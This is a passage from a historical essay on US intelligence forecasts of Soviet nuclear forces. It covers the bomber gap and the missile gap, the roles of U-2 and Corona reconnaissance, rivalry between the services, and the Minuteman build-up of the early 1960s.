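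One objection concerns the Soviet bomb of August 1953, which CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describe as a thermonuclear weapon tested "a scant nine months" after the first American one. By that count, America's real lead was nine months instead of three years, and in both of York's alternatives the Soviet Union would have had some kind of hydrogen bomb at least two years before the United States. King was a reasonable military answer to the Soviet bomb, but it probably would not have reassured Congress, given how Washington had reacted in 1949. York himself expected a bigger crash programme with broader support, so waiting might have led to much the same race a few years later.

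Evidence from Soviet scientists weakens other parts of the case. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin from building it, and that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This makes the committee's hope of leading by example look less realistic, but it does not affect York's two timelines, which already assume that the Soviet Union ignores the example. York also thought that Mike's fallout might have helped Soviet scientists, but Sakharov's colleagues reported that they had learned nothing useful from it. If they were right, a Soviet delay until 1957 or 1958 looks less certain, and the worst plausible alternative deserves more weight.

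York also knew the Soviet dates, which nobody in Washington knew in January 1950. The commissioners thought a Super would take at least three years and that the Soviet Union could build one about as fast as the United States. If the Soviet Union had secretly started in 1947, it might have been about to test one, and if the United States had waited for that test before starting, it would have been about three years behind. Truman could not rule this out, especially after the previous forecasts had failed. York argued that even if the Soviet Union had taken the lead, the existing atomic bombs, together with King, would still have kept the United States safe. The committee had made essentially the same argument in 1949. This argument could justify restraint without an accurate forecast, provided that enough of the bombs would survive a first attack.

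## The bomber gap, 1954–1957

American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build an atomic bomb than it did. It then made the opposite mistake about the aircraft that might carry such bombs to the United States, overestimating how many the Soviet Union would soon have. In 1955 and 1956, many people in Washington came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have more heavy bombers (aircraft able to reach the other country and return) than the United States. This supposed Soviet lead became known as the bomber gap. Most of the lead was still to come, so estimates of it depended on forecasts of what Soviet factories would build by 1959 or 1960.

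The alarm concerned two new Soviet bombers, known in the West as the Bison and the Bear. The Bison was a jet roughly comparable to the American B-52, while the Bear was a slower propeller aircraft with a longer range. An American attaché spotted the Bison at an airfield near Moscow in 1953, and the Soviet Union showed it in public on May Day 1954. The Bison surprised analysts. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later official CIA history, they had expected the Soviet Union to build an intermediate type first, as the United States had done. A 1954 National Intelligence Estimate forecast about 100 Soviet jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. By April 1956, the forecast for the same date had risen to 700, a figure that now included Bears.

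### What analysts could see

The Soviet police state left American intelligence with few informants and little access to military sites. Analysts had to work from air displays, what little information they had about factories, and any markings observers could read on an aircraft.

All Bisons came from one factory, at Fili in Moscow, as the CIA (1965) later confirmed. The CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) shows how little analysts knew about the factory. They measured its roofs on German aerial photographs from September 1942, then added the area of upper floors and new buildings using accounts from returned German prisoners and recent ground photographs. They estimated at least 2.8 million square feet of floorspace, including about 190,000 for final assembly. They did not know the assembly hall's layout and could only guess what happened in the three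 newest buildings.

Floor area helps to show how many aircraft a factory could make with enough workers, engines and materials, but it is much weaker evidence of how many the government has ordered. Serial numbers are better evidence of what a factory has already made. If the factory numbers its aircraft in order from 1, and observers read *k* of the numbers, the highest being *m*, a standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. Four sightings with a highest number of 20 therefore suggest 24 aircraft. The method fails if the factory skips numbers to mislead observers, and it cannot reveal future production.

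### The flypast of 1955

In the best-known story about the bomber gap, ten Bison bombers supposedly flew past the reviewing stand at a 1955 Moscow air display, circled out of sight and returned in a different formation, so observers counted 20. Analysts then assumed the Soviets had up to 40, because an air force can rarely get all its aircraft into the air at once.

There is little evidence for the trick. The CIA history says only that the same ten aircraft "appear" to have flown past in different formations. It cites a book by the historian Lawrence Freedman, and dates the display to Aviation Day on one page and May Day on the next.

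In May 1957 the intelligence agencies completed a secret study of possible Soviet hoaxes, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957). The study pointed out that an overestimate could serve Moscow by making America spend too much and act too cautiously. But the agencies doubted that deception had inflated their count of existing bombers, because the Soviet Union had neglected easy ways to raise it. They also had a better sighting than the one in 1955. On 26 April 1956 competent observers had seen 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together, so they could not have been counting the same planes again as they circled.

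The flypast may still have happened as the story has it, and it could have misled analysts for a time, but it added at most about 30 imaginary aircraft to their count. The hundreds more in the forecasts of 700 and 800 bombers came from assumptions about future production.

### From 75 bombers to 800

In January 1957 the agencies estimated in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (1957) that Soviet units had 40 Bisons and 35 Bears on 1 October 1956. They expected 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960. To reach those numbers in 45 months, the Soviet Union would have to add 460 Bisons, or just over ten a month, and 265 Bears, or about six a month. These rates don't account for crashes or for aircraft kept out of front-line units.

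Soviet factories had so far been much slower. The agencies thought that Fili had built about 40 Bisons by July 1956. If regular production began in January 1955, which is an assumption made here for the sake of the calculation, the average was 2.2 a month. The forecast then amounts to this:

**2.2 Bisons a month × 4.6 × 45 months ≈ 460 more Bisons**

The 4.6 is the assumed growth in the production rate. It was reasonable to assume some growth, because workers get faster with practice. A common rule of thumb in the aircraft industry was that each doubling of total output cut the labour per aircraft by about a fifth. Going from 40 Bisons to 500 takes a little over three and a half doublings, which would let the same workforce build somewhat more than twice as many a month. The rest of the increase, roughly another doubling, would require more workers, longer hours or a second factory. Every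 extra aircraft a month added 45 to the force in 1960, so small changes in these assumptions had a large effect.

The agencies had little direct evidence that the Soviet Union planned such an increase. They cited the growing number of bomber regiments, the replacement of older aircraft and signs of work on refuelling in flight. They also cited an "apparent intent to build up a heavy bomber force", which they inferred because the Soviet Union had developed the two bombers and begun to put them into service. But a government can develop an aircraft, try it in small numbers and decide not to buy many.

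In their study of deception four months later, the agencies admitted that the forecast rested "more on deduction and argument" than an estimate of current strength would. They reasoned that the Soviet Union needed a powerful force able to strike America, that for some years only bombers could provide it, and that it would therefore build heavy bombers. They acknowledged that an error in the current count would only slightly affect the 1960 figure. This made the forecast hard to correct, because analysts could learn that the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than they thought and still expect it to have 800 that year.

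### Symington's hearings

Congress heard a similar forecast in the spring of 1956, when Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the air force, was leading hearings on whether American air power was adequate. The CIA prepared *Communist Bloc Air Capabilities Through Mid-1959* (1956) for his committee on 18 April. In it, the agency's director, Allen Dulles, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 90 operational heavy bombers. He expected it to have 700 by mid-1959, with a large nuclear weapon available for each.

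Dulles's April figure for operational Soviet heavy bombers was already too high. A few months later, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had built only about 80 by 1 July, but they did not lower the forecast to match.

The heavy-bomber comparison also left out much of the American lead. The United States had more than a thousand B-47s, medium jet bombers that could attack the Soviet Union from bases in allied countries or after refuelling in flight. Dulles called the Soviet Badger roughly comparable to the B-47, but the Soviet Union had no similar bases near the United States, and Badgers could cover most important American targets only if they refuelled on the way and did not return. The United States therefore had far more bombers able to reach the enemy, even when a count of heavy bombers alone could suggest a future Soviet lead.

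That summer Congress gave the air force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested, largely to speed up B-52 production. Eisenhower soon received much better information than the senators had.

### The first U-2 flights

The U-2 was a CIA reconnaissance aircraft that flew at about 70,000 feet, beyond the reach of Soviet fighters. It first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, photographing Leningrad's shipyards and several military airfields. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Carmine Vito flew the second mission the next day, over the Fili factory. Three more flights followed on 9 and 10 July. The CIA had led Eisenhower to expect that Soviet radar would not detect the aircraft, but it did, and he stopped the flights when Moscow protested.

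The air force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons. Aerial photographs of nine long-range bomber bases showed none. *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions that this alone did not establish what the factories were producing, but the photographs persuaded the White House to turn down air force requests for still more B-52s.

Congress could not know why the administration was so confident. In November 1956 the CIA began to circulate lower figures for Bison production without revealing that they came from the U-2. Some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money. Others wondered whether the earlier figures had been meant to get the air force more money. Secrecy also kept the photographs from many of the CIA's analysts. This may explain why the October 1957 study of Fili's floor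 area still used German pictures from 1942, although Vito had flown over the plant in July 1956.

The agencies' joint forecasts took much longer to fall. The January 1957 estimate of 800 bombers came six months after the flights. The army's intelligence chief dissented in a footnote, calling a force of that size unlikely. In May the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) compared the previous summer's projection with the latest evidence. The agencies had projected that the Soviet Union would have about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The Board of National Estimates, the CIA body that oversaw the estimates, found 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, almost exactly as many as the agencies had counted the previous October.

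The board concluded that the Soviet programme had "again lagged" and that the forecast of 800 was in doubt, but it left the official forecast uncorrected until that year's full estimate. It had some reason to wait, because there were inconclusive signs that Bison production was finally increasing and more evidence was due within months.

The full estimate, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962*, appeared in November 1957. John Eisenhower, the president's son, who worked in the White House, later compared it with its successor. His *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* shows how far the forecasts for 1960 fell in a single year. These later figures include tankers, which refuel bombers in flight, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier forecasts.

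| Forecast made | For | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Mid-1959 | About 100, jets only |
| April 1956 | Mid-1959 | 700 |
| January 1957 | Mid-1960 | 800 |
| November 1957 | 1960 | 400–600, with tankers |
| 1958 | 1960 | 100–200, with tankers |
| Actual | Peak strength | No more than 150, plus 50 tankers |

The actual figures come from Garthoff, who credits the correction to the U-2, other technical intelligence and the CIA's detailed work on Soviet aircraft factories. That work included the CIA's 28-page study *Production of Bison Aircraft at Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (May 1958). The agencies took about two years after the first U-2 flights to reach a realistic forecast, and by then American alarm had shifted from bombers to missiles.

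Some of the armed services accepted the lower figures faster than others. John Eisenhower recorded that the air force, which wanted more bombers of its own, read the November 1957 range as covering only bombers, with tankers extra. The army and the Joint Staff thought the range too high, and the navy favoured its lower end. The army and navy also had a stake in the question, because they competed with the air force for money, but they were closer to the truth.

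### Capacity and intention

The agencies misjudged what Soviet leaders wanted more than what Soviet industry could do. The Soviet Union was building medium jet bombers quickly. American estimates of the number of Badger medium bombers in service rose from 375 in April 1956 to 585 in October, and Garthoff notes that the agencies underestimated the medium-bomber force in these years. With that capacity, the Soviet Union could probably have built several hundred heavy bombers by 1960 if it had given them priority.

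The bombers might not have been worth having. According to the CIA history, Soviet leaders apparently never thought the Bison satisfactory. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and converted many to tankers. They kept about 100 of the more successful Bears in service, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on intercontinental missiles.

In March 1956, the foreword to the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* warned that the Soviet Union might find it better to concentrate on missiles, and that nobody could be confident of the bomber figures for 1959. The January 1957 estimate repeated much of that foreword but left out the warning. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the army, the navy and the Joint Staff wanted to add a paragraph saying that Moscow might put less effort into heavy bombers, but it appeared only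 in a footnote.

The main text maintained that the Soviet Union would have to rely on bombers until it had missiles, which the agencies did not expect before mid-1960. It did not allow that Soviet leaders might accept several years with only a small force able to reach the United States.

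## The missile gap, 1957–1961

As American intelligence lowered its forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers, it began to predict a large Soviet force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles able to reach another continent. No defence existed against such a missile in flight, and many Americans came to fear a missile gap, in which the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States. In 1958 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962, but in mid-1961 it had four launchers.

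### Sputnik and the Gaither report

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* describes the launch as a psychological shock that made Americans question their own technical competence. The launch also mattered militarily, because a rocket able to put a satellite into orbit might be able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

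That autumn a government-appointed committee chaired by Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on American defences. Fred Kaplan, a journalist and author of a history of nuclear strategy, described its warning at the JFK Library's 2011 forum, *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. The committee foresaw a year of maximum danger, when a surprise missile attack could destroy so many American weapons that the United States could not retaliate in strength.

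This danger depended on how many bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear arm, would survive an attack on their bases, not on which country had more missiles. The committee was in effect applying a standard of sufficiency, as Oppenheimer's advisers had in 1949, but it doubted that the United States would continue to meet it. The number of surviving bombers depended on the number of Soviet missiles, and by one estimate 100 ICBMs could destroy almost all the bases. So even people who cared little about matching the Soviet Union missile for missile needed to know how many it would have.

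### The forecasts

The agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961. According to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, they brought the date forward to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Their new estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), drew on good evidence that the Soviet Union had fired at least 300 shorter-range missiles since 1953. The evidence on ICBMs was much thinner, mainly four launches from the new test range at Tyuratam, in Soviet Central Asia, and two of those had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief thought the test programme for a specific ICBM had not yet begun.

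The table compares the main forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The first two estimates counted missiles at completed launching sites, and the later ones counted launchers.

| Estimate made | For | Soviet ICBMs expected | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1959 to mid-1960 | 100 | 4 or fewer |
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 | 4 to 38 |
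| August 1958 | 1960 | 100 | 4 |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | 4 to 38 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50–200, depending on the agency | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 4 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |

The actual figures come from a secret CIA history by two of the agency's analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter. Bird and Bird published it in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* with other accounts of the episode, including a chapter by Kaplan. Kaplan argues that the number 500 came from the bomber gap. When the 500 bombers failed to appear, he writes, air force intelligence in effect changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

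The estimates themselves give a more mundane explanation. The December 1957 estimate calls its thresholds of ten and 500 missiles "arbitrarily defined". The August 1958 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, adds in a footnote that the numbers measured how many missiles the Soviet Union could produce and deploy, not how many it probably would. Kaplan may still be right, because an analyst who needs an arbitrary number may well pick a familiar one. Either way, a reader who missed the footnote could mistake the numbers for a prediction.

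The Soviet test record soon cast doubt on the forecast. By August 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, a former air force colonel, went with Senator Symington to tell CIA director Allen Dulles that his staff were misleading him and that the true number was much higher. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, an American ICBM, and stood to gain from a larger Soviet programme. But he was right that the test count contradicted the forecast. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service, so a country that had carried out six could hardly be about to deploy 100.

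Lanphier concluded that the CIA had missed some tests. A committee led by an air force officer looked for them and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. The CIA gradually concluded that the test count was right and the forecast was wrong. In August 1959 a panel of experts from industry and the armed services met to review the evidence. It had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests since the previous November, but there had been 15. The panel decided that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, although it still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be operational by late 1962.

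The next major estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, appeared in February 1960 and tried to work out how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. The agencies calculated that 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 would very probably allow the Soviet Union to cripple the American bomber bases. Even then, Moscow would have to expect retaliation from submarines, aircraft carriers and bombers already in the air. Most of the agencies doubted that it would make such an expensive effort for less than decisive superiority, and they settled on 140 to 200 launchers. This reasoning was better than that in the bomber forecasts because it recognized that the Soviet Union might choose to build less than it could. But it still relied on judgments about what Soviet planners ought to want, when the CIA had not identified a single operational launch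 site.

### Which agency forecast what

The agencies' disagreements became much sharper in 1960. Their successive forecasts for mid-1963 show where each agency stood. The Soviet Union actually had 91 launchers by mid-1963.

| Agency | February 1960 | August 1960 | June 1961 | September 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air force | 640 | 700 | 550 | 250 |
| State Department | 350–450 | 400–700 | 200–450 | 75–125 |
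| CIA | 350–450 | 400 | 150–300 | 75–125 |
| Army and navy | 350–450 | 200 | 100–200 | 75–125 |

The air force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, which would justify more American bombers and missiles, and it gave the highest figure every time. The army, which had no long-range nuclear missiles and still competed with the air force for money, gave some of the lowest figures. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and thought these footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services.

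The navy's interest is less clear. It too competed with the air force, but it was about to deploy Polaris, a missile carried by submarines that were hard to find. A large Soviet threat to bomber bases would have been a strong argument for Polaris, yet the navy's estimate was low. Kaplan points out that many naval officers had turned against nuclear weapons after losing a budget fight with the air force. He adds that the head of naval intelligence had long doubted Soviet technical ability, and for years refused to believe that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. So the navy could have reached a low figure because it was used to doubting Soviet abilities.

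John Prados, a historian of American intelligence, said at the JFK Library that a CIA officer who helped draft the estimates had given him a kinder explanation: the army and navy were older services with a more mature view of the country's needs. Kaplan called this "kind of nonsense".

The State Department fits the theory worst. It had no missiles to buy, but its August 1960 estimate of the Soviet programme fell between the CIA's and the air force's, and its June 1961 estimate was again higher than the CIA's. The CIA bought no missiles either, but Prados thinks it had an interest in proving itself at military analysis, which the armed services regarded as their own field. That would give it a reason to disagree with the air force, but not to prefer any particular number.

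Budgets also cannot explain why every agency's forecast was so far off. A CIA briefing note from May 1961 lists the forecasts that the agencies had made the year before for mid-1961. The army and navy had predicted 50 missiles, the CIA 150 and the air force 200. The actual number was four, so the CIA's forecast was much closer to the air force's than to the truth. Rivalry between the services explains much of why some forecasts were higher than others, but most of the error was common to all the agencies.

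Kaplan traces the common error to the belief, which hardly anyone in Washington questioned, that the Soviet Union was trying to build a force able to disarm the United States. A few dozen missiles would have fallen far short of that. The CIA's analysts were slow to accept low missile estimates, even when their own evidence pointed to them, because doing so would have meant changing their minds about what Moscow wanted.

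The air force stated this belief most strongly. Its intelligence chief wrote in a dissent to the February 1960 estimate that the Soviet Union would not be content with deterrence and was aiming at "decisive military superiority". Officers at the Strategic Air Command went further and gave briefings with photographs of barns and medieval monasteries where the missiles might be hidden. They took the lack of visible missiles as a sign of concealment, so no photograph of an ordinary building could have proved them wrong. This is close to the circular argument that Kaufmann treats as a mark of inflation.

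In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the army's intelligence chief drew the opposite lesson. He argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", searches that had found nothing, and that the other agencies overestimated Soviet strength because they dismissed this evidence as insufficient. He was right, though he also had an institutional reason to make the argument.

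The air force's figures also circulated more widely than the other agencies' figures. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to private contractors, including the RAND Corporation, the research institute where the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had done much of the work on the danger to bomber bases. RAND now got its figures from the air force. Its analysts tested their conclusions by assuming that the Soviet Union would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought they were being cautious. According to Kaplan, they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

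### The British comparison

British intelligence estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than American intelligence did, using very similar and perhaps identical raw material. The difference therefore came largely from the analysts' assumptions. This supports Kaplan's view that beliefs about Soviet aims caused much of the American error. It also fits the budget explanation, since British analysts were not competing for American missile funding, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

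The British were not generally better at judging Soviet missiles. Their analysis of medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, was relatively poor for most of the period. The Americans did well on these weapons, at least by 1960. In February of that year they forecast 250 medium-range launchers for mid-1961, and in September 1961 they found 250 to 300. Each country was worse at estimating the missiles that most directly threatened it. This is what one would expect if fear affects judgement, though it may be a coincidence. Both intelligence establishments were also somewhat conservative, and so slow to abandon views they had adopted.

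### Khrushchev's boasts

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did his best to encourage the American mistake. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". In June a CIA paper accepted this as fact.

The missile Khrushchev was boasting about, which the Americans called the SS-6, worked well as a rocket but was impractical as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and used a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so every launch site needed enormous supporting facilities. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. But the Soviets kept testing the SS-6. These tests were the agencies' strongest evidence, and the agencies reasonably took them to mean that the missile would be widely deployed,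 so that part of the overestimate looks more like an honest error than threat inflation.

The historian Timothy Naftali, who has studied Soviet records, argued at the JFK Library that Khrushchev bluffed because he was weak. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might attack them and were not seeking the ability to strike first. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and rely on missiles that would take years to arrive. He knew the country would be behind for a time and wanted to hide its weakness. He apparently did not see that his boasts would encourage the Americans to build more missiles and leave him further behind.

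The boasts might have had less effect if the United States had been able to check them. The U-2 photographed the Tyuratam range in August 1957, but each flight covered only a narrow strip of land, and Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. Analysts expected to find ICBMs near railways, because only trains could move such large missiles. By early 1960 the U-2 had not covered all the main lines, and it had never reached Plesetsk in the far north, one of the most likely sites.

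A photograph of a missile base would have shown that the Soviet Union had deployed ICBMs, but the agencies could not rule out deployment from photographs of empty forest, however many they had. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and classed four others as possible and none as probable. CIA analysts had another reason to doubt a large deployment. Based on American experience, they estimated that a force of 500 missiles might require up to half a million construction workers, who would have been very hard to conceal.

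On 1 May 1960 the CIA sent a U-2 to photograph Plesetsk and other suspected sites. The Soviet Union shot it down near Sverdlovsk and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The loss ended the flights over Soviet territory, so analysts wrote the August estimate without new photographs.

### Eisenhower's judgement

Eisenhower did not believe in the missile gap. When his opponents raised it in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster read the old estimates and reported that they had depended on a series of assumptions about Soviet production, including a second Bison factory that nobody built. Kaplan writes that the report made Eisenhower feel secure in resisting the new alarm.

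Eisenhower's confidence did not depend on having more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. In late 1957 the United States planned to have 65 Atlas missiles ready by 1961, far fewer than even the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have. But according to the February 1960 estimate, Soviet leaders probably believed they could not prevent the nuclear devastation of their country. If so, the United States still had enough weapons to deter an attack. Eisenhower was one of the few leaders in this history to judge his country's position adequate despite an alarming official forecast.

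Eisenhower refused to accept that the country was in enough danger to need the far larger force the air force wanted, but he limited the buildup only in part. Bird and Bird note that after Sputnik the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. It also dispersed its bombers to more bases and worked on keeping some of them in the air, which addressed the Gaither committee's worry without matching Soviet missiles.

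Eisenhower could not explain his reasons in public. On 29 August 1958, Symington gave him a letter warning that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower answered that Symington's informants in the air force could not know everything that people at the top did. He was thinking of the U-2 and of a radar station in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests, but he mentioned neither, so Symington could not tell whether the answer was an evasion.

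The administration then made itself look worse by changing the basis of its forecasts. In 1959 the secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to do rather than what it could do. The change was sensible and the test record supported it, but to senators in an election year it looked like a way to make the problem disappear. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a Senate hearing with Dulles on 29 January, said that he wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the agencies had not merely switched yardsticks but had learned more about Soviet plans. He could not describe his best sources, and the committee remained sceptical.

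Publishing the U-2 photographs would probably not have ended the argument. They covered too little of the Soviet Union to rule out a hidden missile force, as the air force kept pointing out.

### Kennedy and the 1960 campaign

John F. Kennedy, then a Democratic senator, used the missile gap in his 1958 re-election campaign and his 1960 presidential campaign. He blamed budget cuts and mismanagement for "losing the satellite missile race", which suited his wider theme that the country had stagnated under Eisenhower. He also made a more careful argument for allowing generously for uncertainty, which did not require the gap to exist. The evidence, he argued, did not allow Americans to be certain of either safety or disaster, and if the country had to err, "I want us to err on the side of security".

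Historians disagree about how far Kennedy believed in the gap. Kaplan thinks Kennedy believed the country was behind. He argues that members of Congress and presidential candidates knew almost nothing of the secret evidence and "in a certain way, they didn't want to know anything". Naftali finds Kennedy's campaign statements on defence inconsistent, since Kennedy attacked Eisenhower both for doing too little and for being too provocative. That suggests Kennedy was collecting criticisms more than testing them.

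The dispute matters less than it seems, because Kennedy could not have learned from the secret estimates that the gap was imaginary. In the August 1960 estimate, the CIA expected the Soviets to have 400 launchers by mid-1963, and the air force expected 700. Only the army and navy, whom few people took seriously on the subject, expected as few as 200. If Kennedy had read the full estimate, he would have learned that the experts were deeply divided and that no one had found a deployed missile. That should have made an honest candidate more cautious, but nobody in Washington could yet prove that there was no gap.

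On a secret White House recording, Kennedy's secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, blamed the missile gap "myth" on emotional but patriotic people in the Pentagon. Kennedy jokingly described himself as one of the "patriotic and misguided" men who had spread it. He also suggested that Eisenhower's own officials had promoted the idea, which was fair given McElroy's testimony. In 1963 he asked for a study of how the myth had arisen, perhaps because he was puzzled or perhaps because he wanted a record that shared out the blame.

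### Corona

Satellite photographs settled the question of the missile gap. Eisenhower had approved Corona, a secret programme of photographic satellites, in February 1958. The early launches failed, but in August 1960 a satellite returned 20 pounds of film with more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had produced. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but breadth mattered more than detail because analysts needed to search every region where a missile base might be.

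The August photographs gave no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. A December flight took the first satellite pictures of an ICBM site, at Plesetsk. Other evidence helped analysts explain the missing missiles. In October 1960 a new type of ICBM had exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces, and the agencies slowly worked out that the Soviet Union was developing a successor to the SS-6. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, told them that Khrushchev's great missile force was a hoax. A single agent could be mistaken or lying, so the CIA treated his report as support for a low estimate, not as proof.

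By June the agencies had cut their forecasts, but they admitted they could not tell whether the Soviet Union had few missiles or had hidden them well. Better photographs that summer showed that many suspected sites contained no missiles. They also showed that the sites under construction resembled the launching areas at the test range, so analysts knew what to look for elsewhere.

In September the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), which put current Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. They believed they now had good satellite coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. The lower figure allowed for little more than the test range and one other complex, and the upper figure allowed for a few that the satellites had missed. The estimate still allowed for uncertainty, but of about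 15 launchers rather than several hundred.

Only the air force dissented. It put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50, less than half its June figure, but still called them a serious threat to American nuclear forces. Four days after the estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the Soviet Union had well under 50 ICBMs. By then the United States had more ICBMs than the Soviet Union, and had probably been ahead since 1959.

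## Why the American missile build-up went on after the gap disappeared, 1961–1968

By the autumn of 1961 American officials knew that there was no missile gap and that the United States was well ahead. Over the next six years the country still deployed 656 Polaris missiles on submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles, new solid-fuelled ICBMs that could wait in underground silos and fire at short notice. A mistaken count of existing Soviet missiles could no longer explain the build-up.

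### What Washington knew

Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, recalled in a WGBH interview that he and McNamara had realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". McNamara told reporters this, which embarrassed the White House. Yet budget papers published by the Office of the Historian show that he was then proposing an extra $1.1 billion for strategic forces and continental air defence. He also proposed doubling Minuteman production capacity so that he could order more missiles later.

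*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* compared the two countries' forces in September 1961. In the middle of that year the United States had 42 ICBMs, 80 Polaris missiles and 1,720 bombers, 555 of them B-52s. McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 ICBM launchers, more than the 10 to 25 in that September's intelligence estimate. It also had about 150 heavy bombers and 1,000 medium ones, counting tankers, and some 20 submarines that had to surface to fire short-range missiles. The two countries were therefore fairly close in ICBMs, but the United States led in almost everything else.

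Gilpatric made the lead public on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. According to extracts in Time, he said that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much destructive power as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He later said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting) that the speech related to both the Berlin crisis and discussions with NATO allies.

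By most standards, a country has a large lead if its damaged force matches its rival's undamaged one. But Gilpatric also announced that the administration had sped up Polaris and expanded Minuteman production capacity. He cited "the likelihood of future improvements" in Soviet forces.

### How many Minutemen?

Eisenhower's outgoing administration had set a goal of 540 Minuteman missiles by mid-1964. McNamara planned only slightly more by that date, 600, but recommended expanding to 900 in silos and 100 on railway cars by mid-1967, with another 200 in silos by 1969. The air force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on railway cars by 1967.

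For the 1963 budget, the air force asked for 600 Minutemen in silos on top of the 600 already on order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff collectively asked for 300 more, and McNamara asked for 100. The heads of the army and navy thought the country should buy at most 100 more.

General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, protested in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that such reductions were unjustified. He also accused McNamara of assuming a Soviet threat "of unrealistic dimensions", although the air force usually gave the highest forecasts of any service. His complaint makes more sense given that the air force wanted its missiles to attack Soviet missiles, which was harder to justify if the Soviet force was bigger and better protected. McNamara's analysts calculated that even the services' larger force would probably destroy only a quarter of the ICBMs that the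 Soviet Union might have in hardened silos by 1967.

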